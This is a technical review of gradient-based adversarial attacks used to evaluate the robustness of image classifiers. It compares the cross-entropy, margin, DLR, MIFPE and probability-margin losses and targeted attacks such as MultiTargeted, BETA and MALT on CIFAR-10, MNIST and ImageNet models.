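Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same positive constant changes none of its decisions, because the largest logit stays the largest, but it does change the gradient of cross-entropy. With logits of (10, 4, 0) and the true class first, the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy gives the runner-up's logit a weight of 0.0025. Scaling the logits to (100, 40, 0) reduces that weight to about 9 × 10⁻²⁷. The original and scaled models are equally robust, but an attack that uses cross-entropy may work on the original and fail on the scaled one.

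*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of untargeted PGD on cross-entropy, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, on 1,000 test images. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the loss. With the original logits, almost every entry of the pixel gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits alone produced a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

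Their results on the full test set, with the original logits, show how large the error can be. The model classified 81.30% of clean images correctly, and cross-entropy reduced this only to 78.94%. All six versions of PGD that they tried gave the same figure, with step sizes from a tenth of the budget to twice it, because changing the step size has no effect when the gradient is zero. An attack on the logit margin reduced accuracy to about 40%.

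Any evaluator can repeat this test. The model's true robustness can't depend on the divisor, so if the measured accuracy changes with it, at least one of the measurements is wrong, and the lowest is the closest to the truth.

Division also changes the direction of the attack, so no single divisor suits every model. With logits (10, 4, 0), cross-entropy pushes up the runner-up's logit about 55 times as hard as the third class's. After division by 10, the logits are (1, 0.4, 0) and the weights are about (−0.48, 0.29, 0.19). Much of the upward push now goes to the third class, which is unlikely to overtake the true one. A very large divisor would make the attack push up all the wrong classes almost equally.

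### What normalizing the gradient repairs

The length of the gradient normally doesn't affect a PGD step, which follows either the gradient's sign or the gradient divided by its norm. Leaving out this normalization can make the margin look like a better loss than it is. At logits (10, 4, 0), the margin's weights are about 400 times larger than those of untargeted cross-entropy, but the directions are almost the same. An attack that adds the raw gradient, with a step size that suits the margin, would barely change the image with cross-entropy. The margin would then succeed where cross-entropy fails because its steps are longer. Normalizing both gradients would remove most of the difference.

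The sign step can't restore a gradient that has vanished completely, however, because the sign of zero is zero. It also can't correct a gradient in which only some of the weights have vanished. With logits of (100, 40, 0) in 32-bit arithmetic, the weight on the true logit rounds to zero but the runner-up's tiny weight does not, so the attack raises the runner-up's logit and ignores the true one. If brightening a pixel raises the true logit by 3 and the runner-up's by 2, the attacker should darken that pixel, but the sign step uses the damaged gradient and brightens it by the full step size.

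Normalization also can't help if the loss rewards the wrong outcome. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) calls an attack loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Untargeted cross-entropy fails this test when there are three or more classes. If the first class is the true one, an image with probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) is correctly classified and has a cross-entropy of 0.92, while an image with probabilities (0.45, 0.55, 0) is misclassified and has a cross-entropy of only 0.80. The largest wrong logit minus the true class's logit is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image.

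### The difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Write z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) and so on for the logits in decreasing order. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The numerator is the margin. Multiplying every logit by a constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally, and adding a constant to every logit changes neither. Scaling the logits from (10, 4, 0) to (100, 40, 0) changes the margin from −6 to −60, but DLR stays at −0.6 (−6/10 and −60/100). DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only for a misclassified one.

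The denominator uses the third-largest logit instead of the second because dividing the margin by z_(1) − z_(2) would always give −1 on a correctly classified image, so the loss would have zero gradient. DLR therefore requires at least three classes.

With a fixed target t, the numerator becomes the margin between the target and the true class. The original denominator then causes trouble whenever the target has the third-largest logit, because the loss is again exactly −1. Croce and Hein avoid this by averaging the third and fourth logits:

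Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

For logits of (10, 4, 0, −2) with the third class as the target, the loss is −10/11, or about −0.91, and it increases as the target's logit increases. This version requires at least four classes.

DLR's denominator also changes with the image, so its gradient differs from the margin's by more than scale. At logits of (10, 4, 0), where the first belongs to the true class, the gradient of DLR is (−0.04, 0.10, −0.06), compared with (−1, 1, 0) for the margin. The attack therefore pushes the third logit down harder than the true one. Croce and Hein intended the denominator to favour images where the top two logits are level and well above the third. But when the second and third logits are close, much of the downward push is wasted. At (10, 1, 0) the gradient is (−0.01, 0.10, −0.09), so nearly all of that push falls on the third logit,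 which isn't preventing a misclassification.

Ordinary changes in the scale of the logits alter only the size of the margin loss's gradient, which the sign step ignores. Croce and Hein claim only that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask this gradient. When DLR outperforms the margin loss under an L-infinity budget, the more likely reason is that the gradients of the two losses point in different directions.

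### Comparing the losses on 43 models

Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on 43 deterministic models trained for L-infinity robustness. All attacks were untargeted and used 100 steps and five restarts. They used ordinary PGD, PGD with momentum, and Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. With Auto-PGD, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for the margin and 48.53% for DLR. The most successful fixed-step version gave 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47%, so DLR's small advantage over the margin appeared only with the adaptive step size.

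The results behind these averages differ greatly between models. The table below shows Auto-PGD results, to within 0.1 points, for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and four defences on which the losses gave very different results. The four are the defence by Atzmon and colleagues, a network that Pang and colleagues (2020) trained with a modified loss and no adversarial training, an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues (2019), and one of two networks by Wang and Zhang (2019).

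| Defence | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 78.9% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 85.6% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 98.9% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8% | 67.8% | 63.8% | 36.6% |

The defences by Atzmon, Pang and Taghanaki and their colleagues account for about three quarters of the gap between cross-entropy and the margin. On the other 40 models, the gap averages only about 1.2 points. On Mądry and colleagues' network, cross-entropy was the strongest of the three losses. The choice of loss therefore changed the result by a point or two for most adversarially trained models of that period, but for a few it determined whether the evaluator discovered that the defence had failed.

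DLR's average also depends heavily on three models. It beat the margin by 14 to 27 points on Wang and Zhang's two networks and on a defence by Zhang and Xu (2020). Without those three, the margin would have the lower average, by about 0.4 points. On all three, ordinary PGD worked best with steps of twice the budget, so large that the attack resembles a random search. Croce and Hein suspect that defences like these distort the loss surface and make it unsuitable for gradient methods.

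They prefer DLR because its failures were less severe. Comparing each loss's best result over all the PGD variants, they found the margin loss up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. They illustrate the scale problem with the defence by Atzmon and colleagues, but the margin loss beat DLR on that model by about 4.5 points. The model's top logit leads by so much that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. The margin loss's gradient does not, and DLR appears to do worse because it changes the gradient's direction. Under L2 budgets, the three losses gave almost the same results.

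Cross-entropy worked better than DLR against defences that randomize their computation. It gave a lower robust accuracy in all nine configurations that Croce and Hein tested, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. A randomized model can classify the same image differently from one run to the next, so an image just past the decision boundary may not stay misclassified. Cross-entropy keeps reducing the model's confidence in the true class after the image crosses the boundary.

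### Rescaling the logits inside cross-entropy

Another correction keeps cross-entropy and rescales its input separately for each image. Yu and Xu proposed this in 2023 under the name MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". With Δ = z_(1) − z_(2), the loss is

MIFPE(z, y) = cross-entropy of class y for the logits T · z / Δ, with T = 1

The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. For logits of both (10, 4, 0) and (100, 40, 0), the rescaled logits are (1.67, 0.67, 0), the true class has a probability of 0.64, and the weights are about (−0.36, 0.24, 0.12), leaving out the common factor of 1/Δ. The gap between the top two rescaled logits is always 1, so the true class's probability never exceeds 0.73 and the gradient can't saturate.

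Unlike DLR, MIFPE works with two classes, and it uses every logit. Far from the boundary, many rival classes influence the attack. As the attack nears the boundary, Δ becomes small, so the rescaling stretches the logits and the classes below the top two get almost no weight. For example, logits of (7, 6.9, 0) are rescaled to (70, 69, 0).

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, tried to replace T = 1 with a value derived from theory. They analyse rounding errors separately for targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after the attack succeeds. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, they bound the relative error of the gradient by

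ε_max / |c · (1 − p_y) · ∇(z_(2) − z_(1))|, where c = T/Δ

Here p_y is the probability after rescaling, and the constant ε_max is 2⁻¹⁰ for 16-bit, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit and 2⁻⁵² for 64-bit arithmetic. The best T maximizes the denominator. A very small T shrinks c, and a very large T shrinks 1 − p_y, so the best T lies in between.

With two classes, the part of the denominator that depends on T is T/(1 + exp(T)), which peaks at T ≈ 1.28. At T = 1 it is 97% of its maximum. With ten classes and the nine wrong ones tied, the peak moves to T ≈ 2.1, and the value at T = 1 is 70% of the maximum.

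Yu and colleagues report that their version, T-MIFPE, outperforms cross-entropy, the margin, DLR and the original MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Any improvement over the original may come less from smaller rounding errors than from the way changing T redistributes the weights among the wrong classes. The optimal T reduces the bound by 3% and 30% in the two cases above. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are normally tiny once the gap between the top logits is 1, so reducing them by even 30% should rarely change the sign of a pixel's gradient.

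### Switching losses during the attack

Since no single loss was best on every model, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, used several in one run. They divide T steps into K equal stages, with a different loss in each:

L(x, y) = L_k(x, y) for steps from (k − 1)T/K up to kT/K

Each stage starts from the image that the previous one produced. With 100 steps and two stages, the attack might use cross-entropy for 50 steps and the margin loss for the other 50. Splitting the steps this way doesn't change the total number of gradient computations.

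Antoniou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a linear classifier that has two inputs and three classes. At the starting point the logits are about (0.11, −0.44, −0.49), with the true class first. The second class has the larger wrong logit, but its boundary is 0.72 away in L2 distance, while the third class's boundary is only 0.50 away. Their stated budget of 0.4 is therefore too small for any attack to succeed, but with a budget of 0.6 the example behaves as they describe. An attack on the margin moves towards the second class, reaches the edge of the budget and stays there. An attack on cross-entropy gives the two wrong classes almost equal weight at first, then turns towards the third class as its logit rises, and crosses the boundary on the second step.

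Antoniou and colleagues then tested 25 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. They ran each attack for 100 steps, with a step size of a quarter of the budget and without restarts or a random start. Combining cross-entropy with the margin or with DLR beat both component losses on all 25 models. Cross-entropy followed by the margin improved on the better component by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Adding a third stage made little difference.

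Combining the margin with DLR gave almost the same results as the margin alone. This suggests that the gain comes from combining a loss that covers many rival classes with one that focuses on a single rival, and that switching losses alone does little. Antoniou and colleagues always put cross-entropy first in these tests, so the results don't show how much the order matters.

On 15 CIFAR-10 models, the three-stage attack reduced robust accuracy by an average of 0.42 points more than the best of AutoAttack's gradient-based components. Antoniou and colleagues ran untargeted versions of those components with 100 steps each, while standard AutoAttack runs two of them against nine target classes. The comparison shows that switching uses computation efficiently, but not that it can replace the full suite.

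### The probability margin loss

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, return to a difference of probabilities:

L_pm = p_max − p_y

where p_max is the largest probability among the wrong classes. Its gradient combines the two cross-entropy gradients:

∇L_pm = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

The logit margin weights the same two gradients equally. In the loss described here, the part that moves the image away from the true class dominates at first, and the part that moves it towards the most probable wrong class counts for more as that class's probability grows.

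This loss does not correct for scale. At (10, 4, 0) its weights on the top two logits are about −0.005 and 0.005, nearly as small as those of untargeted cross-entropy, and at (100, 40, 0) they are almost zero. Apart from the fixed target, it is the same quantity as objective f2, which reached only 44% of its targets in Carlini and Wagner's comparison. Xie and colleagues use the sign step, which makes up for a small gradient, and they test adversarially trained models, which tend to be less confident. Their results are therefore weak evidence about models whose softmax has saturated, and an evaluator who suspects saturation should use a different loss.

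They tested 29 leading RobustBench models with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. With 100 steps of ordinary PGD, the probability margin gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on every model. It beat the best of those three by 0.03 to 1.56 points, with the largest difference on ImageNet.

Under ordinary PGD, alternating losses and MIFPE both beat the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models. The exception was an ImageNet defence that mixes two classifiers, where MIFPE was more than 3 points worse. The table gives robust accuracy for the first model that Xie and colleagues list for each dataset. All the attacks use 100 steps except AutoAttack, which uses 4,900.

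| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 73.98% | 48.19% | 59.47% |
| PGD, DLR | 72.03% | 43.93% | 59.80% |
| PGD, logit margin | 71.94% | 43.90% | 59.31% |
| PGD, probability margin | 71.76% | 43.66% | 57.97% |
| PGD, MIFPE | 71.25% | 43.03% | 57.58% |
| PGD, alternating losses | 71.15% | 43.00% | 57.50% |
| Probability margin attack | 71.10% | 42.83% | 57.35% |
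| AutoAttack | 71.10% | 42.68% | 57.26% |

Xie and colleagues' full method, the probability margin attack (PMA), uses one part of the loss for its first 25 steps and the whole loss for the remaining 75. According to their algorithm, that part is −p_y in a single run. The gradient of −p_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y, so the sign steps are the same as those of untargeted cross-entropy. PMA is therefore another attack that starts with cross-entropy and then switches to a margin. It also reduces its step size within each stage, so the loss isn't the only reason for its advantage over the PGD attacks in the table. On all 29 models, its result was within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's, in about 3% of the running time.

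### A million images without labels

This speed let Xie and colleagues attack the top five ImageNet models on a much larger set of images. They started with Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned images from the web, and removed broken links and meaningless pictures such as icons. They then kept a million images whose scores on a statistical measure of unusualness were close to the median.

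Because these images have no ImageNet labels, Xie and colleagues treated each model's prediction on the clean image as correct and counted an attack as successful if it changed that prediction. They call the share of unchanged predictions relative robustness. It fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test images to below 19% on the new ones, and the ranking of the models changed. Relative robustness was 3.6 to 11.9 percentage points lower under PMA than under PGD on cross-entropy.

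They describe the drop as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation, but the type of image is a more plausible explanation than the number. Many web photographs show scenes that fit none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For such a photograph, the model's top class often scores only slightly higher than several other poor matches, so a small perturbation can easily change the prediction. The number of images is unlikely to be the cause, because a random sample of 10,000 estimates a percentage to within about one point and would have shown the same drop.

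The experiment also provides less evidence about the attack's accuracy than its size suggests. Xie and colleagues estimated that AutoAttack would take months on the full set, so they ran it on only 10,000 images. AutoAttack's figures on those images were 0.1 to 0.8 points lower than the figures they list for PMA. For one model, they report running times of 718 seconds for PMA and 22,328 seconds for AutoAttack. These times must also refer to a subset, because attacking a million images with 100 steps each in 718 seconds would require about 139,000 gradient computations per second on a single consumer graphics card.

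## Running the attack against every target class

Most evaluations are untargeted and test whether any change within the budget can make the classifier wrong. An evaluator can run this test with a best-case targeted attack, which tries each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10, this takes nine runs per image, each raising the margin z_t − z_y for a different target t.

In theory, running a targeted attack against every wrong class solves the same problem as maximizing the largest wrong logit minus the true one. Both look for the largest value of z_i − z_y over all wrong classes and all allowed perturbations, and the order of the two maxima doesn't change the result. The order does matter for a gradient search. An untargeted margin attack raises whichever wrong logit is largest at the current image. That logit may be unable to exceed the true one anywhere within the budget, and the gradient doesn't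 show whether another class's logit could.

Such a run is also easier than a true targeted attack because any wrong prediction will do. Raising z_t − z_y can leave a third class on top, as in the earlier cat example, but that still counts as a success here. The two-logit margin is therefore enough. With targeted cross-entropy, part of the gradient would go toward lowering the third class's logit, which is unnecessary.

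### The MultiTargeted attack

In 2019, Gowal and colleagues named this procedure MultiTargeted. For one image with true class y, it runs as follows:

1. List the target classes, normally every class except y.
2. Take the first target t and start from a random point within the budget.
3. Take K PGD steps that raise z_t − z_y.
4. Check the prediction after every step. If it is any class other than y, record the perturbed image and stop.
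5. If the run fails, repeat it from new random starts as often as computing time allows, then move on to the next target.
6. If every run for every target fails, count the image as robust to this attack.

The result is an untargeted robust accuracy, so an evaluator can compare it directly with the figure from untargeted PGD. To keep the comparison fair, Gowal and colleagues divide the same total number of random starts among the targets. If untargeted PGD gets 180 starts on CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted gets 20 for each of the nine incorrect classes.

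To save time, the attacker can target only the T wrong classes with the largest logits. With T = 2, the attacker runs the attack twice per round instead of nine times.

### A one-dimensional example

Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a linear classifier that has three classes and a single number as its input. The following figures reproduce the behaviour they describe. The true class is 0, the perturbation δ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the two logit differences are

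z_1 − z_0 = −1.2 + δ

z_2 − z_0 = −1.2 − 1.5δ

Increasing δ raises class 1's difference, but it is still −0.2 at δ = 1, so class 1 can never be the predicted class. Decreasing δ raises class 2's difference, which reaches +0.3 at δ = −1.

PGD on the untargeted margin follows whichever difference is larger at the current point. To the right of zero, class 1's difference is larger, so the attack moves right, reaches the edge of the budget and fails. To the left of zero, it follows class 2's difference and succeeds. A uniformly random start falls to the left half the time, so at least one of two restarts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. MultiTargeted runs once against each class. Its run against class 2 moves left from any starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

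In a more extreme version, the region that leads to class 2 is so small that ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeds only 25% of the time. Each start then has about a 13% chance of success, and PGD would need 21 starts to raise the overall chance to 95%.

### The guarantee for linear models

The same reasoning works with any number of inputs and classes. Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds an optimal attack if the model is linear, the set of allowed inputs is convex and the attack runs at least once per wrong class. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. L2 budgets, L-infinity budgets and the valid pixel range are all convex.

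The proof uses the fact that, for a linear model and a fixed target, z_t − z_y is a linear function of the input. Its gradient is the same everywhere, and on a convex set every local maximum is also a global one, so gradient ascent reaches the best point from any start. Under an L-infinity budget, a single sign step of size 2ε followed by clipping is enough. The untargeted margin is the largest of several linear functions, which makes it convex, so gradient ascent can stop at different local maxima depending on where it starts. Cross-entropy has the same problem.

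To see how often this matters, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers, drawing all weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1. They set the input to zero and the budget to 1, and took the class with the largest logit at zero as the true class. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where an attack was possible. It never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but succeeded only 92.39% of the time when just one was. These figures imply that just one wrong class was reachable in about half of the vulnerable cases.

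In a repeat of the test with more classes, ordinary PGD again did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable. A good defence leaves few wrong classes reachable, so ordinary PGD is most likely to overestimate the robustness of the models that are hardest to attack.

The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks in general. A linear model maps a convex set of inputs to a convex set of logit vectors, but a deep network can map it to one that isn't convex. A run against the right target can then get stuck too and may need several restarts, but splitting a fixed number of restarts over nine targets leaves fewer for each. Gowal and colleagues constructed two almost identical problems with a non-convex set, in which a slight shift of the input determined whether ordinary PGD or MultiTargeted was more likely to succeed.

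A second version of the theorem requires only that the network be linear within the perturbation budget around the attacked image. Adversarial training tends to smooth networks near the training images, which brings them closer to meeting this condition. Whether they come close enough has to be tested experimentally.

### Results on public models

Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD on three models from public leaderboards. They gave both attacks the same number of gradient computations and 1,000 steps per run. They tuned ordinary PGD by grid search but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed, which if anything favoured ordinary PGD. The combined attack in the table adds the untargeted margin as a tenth loss, which takes about 11% more computation. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

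| Model and L-infinity budget | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted | Combined | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.42% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.51% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.44% |

Attacking every target class lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, and it accounts for only part of the improvement over the leaderboards' earlier figures. The TRADES leaderboard listed 56.53% accuracy under an attack that took 1,000 sign steps on cross-entropy. Ordinary PGD with better tuning and more restarts lowered that by 2.83 points, and covering every target lowered it by another 0.63. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the listed accuracy was 45.21%, and the corresponding reductions were 0.70 and 0.46 points.

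On MNIST, ordinary PGD did slightly better than either version of MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suspected that the MNIST network was too far from linear. To test this, they collected logit gradients at a hundred random points within the perturbation budget around each of several test images. If a network is close to linear, those gradients nearly all lie along a few directions. The CIFAR-10 networks' gradients fit this pattern better than the MNIST networks' did.

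They also trained two MNIST networks, one of them much smaller and more nearly linear. With equal computation, MultiTargeted beat ordinary PGD on the small network (73.56% against 74.13%) but lost on the larger one (92.96% against 91.98%). With nine times as much computation, it roughly matched ordinary PGD on the larger network, at 92.05%. These results fit the explanation, but they cover only three MNIST networks, and the small one differs from the others in more than its linearity.

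On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues also varied the number of targets when attacking four adversarially trained networks, with 200 steps per run. Two targets were enough to clearly beat ordinary PGD on every network except Mądry and colleagues'. Extra restarts hardly helped ordinary PGD, and MultiTargeted with one restart per class was more effective than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

Facebook researchers had released two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, a standard ResNet-152 and a version with added blocks meant to remove noise. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the second network looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the added blocks reduce the number of classes an attack can reach, which makes ordinary PGD more likely to miss the ones that remain.

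The gap can be much larger than half a point. For the strongest network in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), accuracy was 61.10% under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted used 200 steps and 20 restarts for each target class, or up to 36,000 gradient computations per image.

Croce and Hein made the broadest comparison, running their Auto-PGD attack with the DLR loss and with targeted DLR. The untargeted attack had five restarts, and the targeted one ran once against each of the nine wrong classes with the largest logits. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models. The exception was a discontinuous classifier, whose gradients are misleading for both attacks. For the 24 CIFAR-10 models with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the median reduction was about 2.8 points and the largest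 was 12.5. On MNIST, the targeted attack was weaker for six of nine models.

These differences overstate the effect of covering the targets, because the targeted attack also made 900 gradient computations per image to the untargeted attack's 500, and the two losses have different denominators. But the extra computation seems unlikely to explain gaps of ten points, since Gowal and colleagues gained little from extra restarts.

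Some defences require the attacker to fix a target class. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 defence that has a separate detector for each class. The attacker must first make the classifier predict a class t and then make the detector for t accept the input, so the attacker needs to know t before defining the second objective. In another version of the defence, the detectors also do the classifying. Running 100 PGD steps per target against that version lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

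### The negative margin and BETA

Robey and colleagues reached the same kind of attack from the theory of adversarial training. They call z_j − z_y the negative margin of class j, because it is positive when class j beats the true class. Their Proposition 1 concerns the pair of class j* and perturbation δ* that maximizes this quantity over all wrong classes and the whole budget:

- If the maximum is positive, x + δ* is an adversarial example.
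- If the maximum is zero or less, no perturbation within the budget makes a wrong class overtake the true one.

Unlike the theorem for MultiTargeted, this holds for any classifier, however non-linear, because the largest margin is positive exactly when the classifier errs.

The proposition depends on finding the global maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network don't guarantee. If PGD ends with a negative value, it may have stopped at a poor local maximum. Proposition 1 shows that the margin is the right quantity to maximize, and Gowal and colleagues' theorem identifies models on which gradient steps will maximize it.

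Cross-entropy has no equivalent of Proposition 1, and Robey and colleagues give a linear classifier on which even maximizing it exactly fails to cause a possible misclassification. The classifier has two inputs and the logits (−x_2, −x_1, x_1), and the first class is the true one. At the input (0, −1) the logits are (1, 0, 0), and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.8. Cross-entropy within that budget is largest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97, but the logits there are (0.2, 0, 0), so the classification is still correct. An attack on the margin of the third class moves to about (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and the classifier is wrong, although the cross-entropy is only 0.92.

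This example is evidence against cross-entropy, but it doesn't show that separate runs are necessary. The untargeted margin would also succeed from almost any start, because both wrong classes are reachable. Proposition 1 applies both to one search over the largest wrong logit and to separate searches for each class. Robey and colleagues split the search because each problem is then smooth, whereas the largest wrong logit has a kink wherever two classes tie.

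Their attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), keeps one perturbation for each wrong class. At every step, it updates each perturbation to raise that class's margin and projects it back into the budget. After the last step, it returns the perturbation with the largest margin. They used the RMSprop optimizer, which divides each pixel's gradient by a running average of its recent size. BETA is essentially MultiTargeted with one restart and all the targets optimized in parallel.

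Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. BETA and targeted Auto-PGD each used 30 steps and one restart, while AutoAttack used 100 steps. The table shows three of the nine models, including those with the smallest and largest gaps.

| Model | BETA | Targeted Auto-PGD | AutoAttack | BETA minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
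| Wang et al. (2023), larger network | 70.78% | 70.75% | 70.69% | 0.09 |
| Rebuffi et al. (2021), WRN-70-16 with the largest gap | 66.75% | 66.71% | 66.58% | 0.17 |
| Pang et al. (2022) | 63.38% | 63.37% | 63.35% | 0.03 |

On all nine models, BETA's estimate of robust accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's, or 3 to 17 images if all 10,000 test images were used. BETA was also about five times faster on average. But targeted Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein had published three years earlier, matched or slightly beat BETA on every model with the same number of steps. The experiment is good evidence that 30 steps against every target are nearly enough to evaluate strong adversarially trained models, but it gives no reason to prefer BETA to the older attack. It also included no defences that mask their gradients, against which AutoAttack's other components would matter most.

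### Optimizer, step size and restarts

For a fixed target the loss is simple, so most of the remaining choices concern how to maximize it. Gowal and colleagues use the Adam optimizer with a step size of 0.1, then cut it to 0.01 halfway through the run and to 0.001 after three quarters. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the first steps are three times as large as the budget and move the image from one side of the allowed region to the other. The last steps change each pixel by about a thirtieth of the budget.

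They found Adam more consistent than the sign step and less sensitive to step size. The sign step sometimes worked better on networks with saturating activation functions such as the sigmoid. The common default, which takes sign steps of a tenth of the perturbation budget on cross-entropy, was never the best setting on any model they tested over a year. For ordinary PGD, they recommend tuning the optimizer, loss and step size with a single restart, then adding as many restarts as computing time allows.

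Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, starts with steps of 2ε and reviews progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found has not improved since then.

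Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss for the step size to pass the first test. Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far. If it halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the final step size is ε/128. Each update also uses momentum, combining three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move.

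The attack takes large steps early to explore the perturbation budget, then smaller ones to refine the best point found. The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run differ from a complete 100-step run. The longer run raises the loss more slowly at first but reaches a higher loss by the end. In Croce and Hein's comparison of losses, Auto-PGD on the untargeted margin beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 37 of the 43 models.

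An adaptive step size seems to reduce the need for restarts. On the network where reaching 56.30% took up to 36,000 gradient computations per image, Croce and Hein's targeted attack reached 56.27% with 900. On CIFAR-10, an evaluator should therefore run the attack once on each of the nine targets before restarting it on any of them. For MNIST networks, or any model that behaves less linearly within the perturbation budget, it makes sense to use some of those runs for an untargeted attack with several restarts.

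Attacking nine targets with 100 steps each takes 900 gradient computations per CIFAR-10 image, or up to 9 million for the full test set. Each computation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The total can be lower because the attack can skip images that the model already misclassifies and stop at the first success on the others. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, only about 44% of the images would need all nine runs.

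Evaluators with limited computing power often use fewer steps or images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduced AutoAttack's gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, left out one of its components and tested on a fixed quarter of the images. Its accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. Some of that difference may come from the sample, since an estimate from 2,500 images has a standard error of up to one point. This is adequate for ranking models that differ by several points, but not for claiming a record by a few tenths of a point.

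If attacking even a few target classes takes too much compute, the best substitutes are the two single-run attacks described earlier, the alternating losses of Antoniou and colleagues and the probability margin attack of Xie and colleagues.

### Datasets with 1,000 classes

Targeting every wrong class on ImageNet would take 999 runs per image, or 99,900 gradient computations at 100 steps per run, so attacks usually target only the few wrong classes with the largest logits. Gowal and colleagues found that two targets were enough to beat ordinary PGD on all three of their ImageNet models. Croce and Hein's targeted attack, with nine targets, lowered one ImageNet model's robust accuracy at 4/255 from 32.0% to 27.7%.

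A large logit doesn't always mark the easiest target, however. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by an estimate of distance instead. In a linear model, the L2 distance from an image to the boundary with class i is

(z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_i − ∇z_y‖

The numerator is the gap the attack must close, and the denominator is how fast that gap closes as the image moves in the best direction. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds class A's by 2 and class B's by 5, and the denominators are 1 for A and 5 for B. Class A has the larger logit, but its boundary is at distance 2, while class B's is at distance 1. For an L-infinity budget, the denominator in a linear model would be the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference's entries.

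Their method, MALT, takes the 100 wrong classes with the largest logits, computes this ratio for each at the clean image, and runs targeted Auto-PGD on the nine with the smallest values. MALT succeeded on two ImageNet images where AutoAttack failed, by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. Melamed and colleagues report that on several robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, plus a few more.

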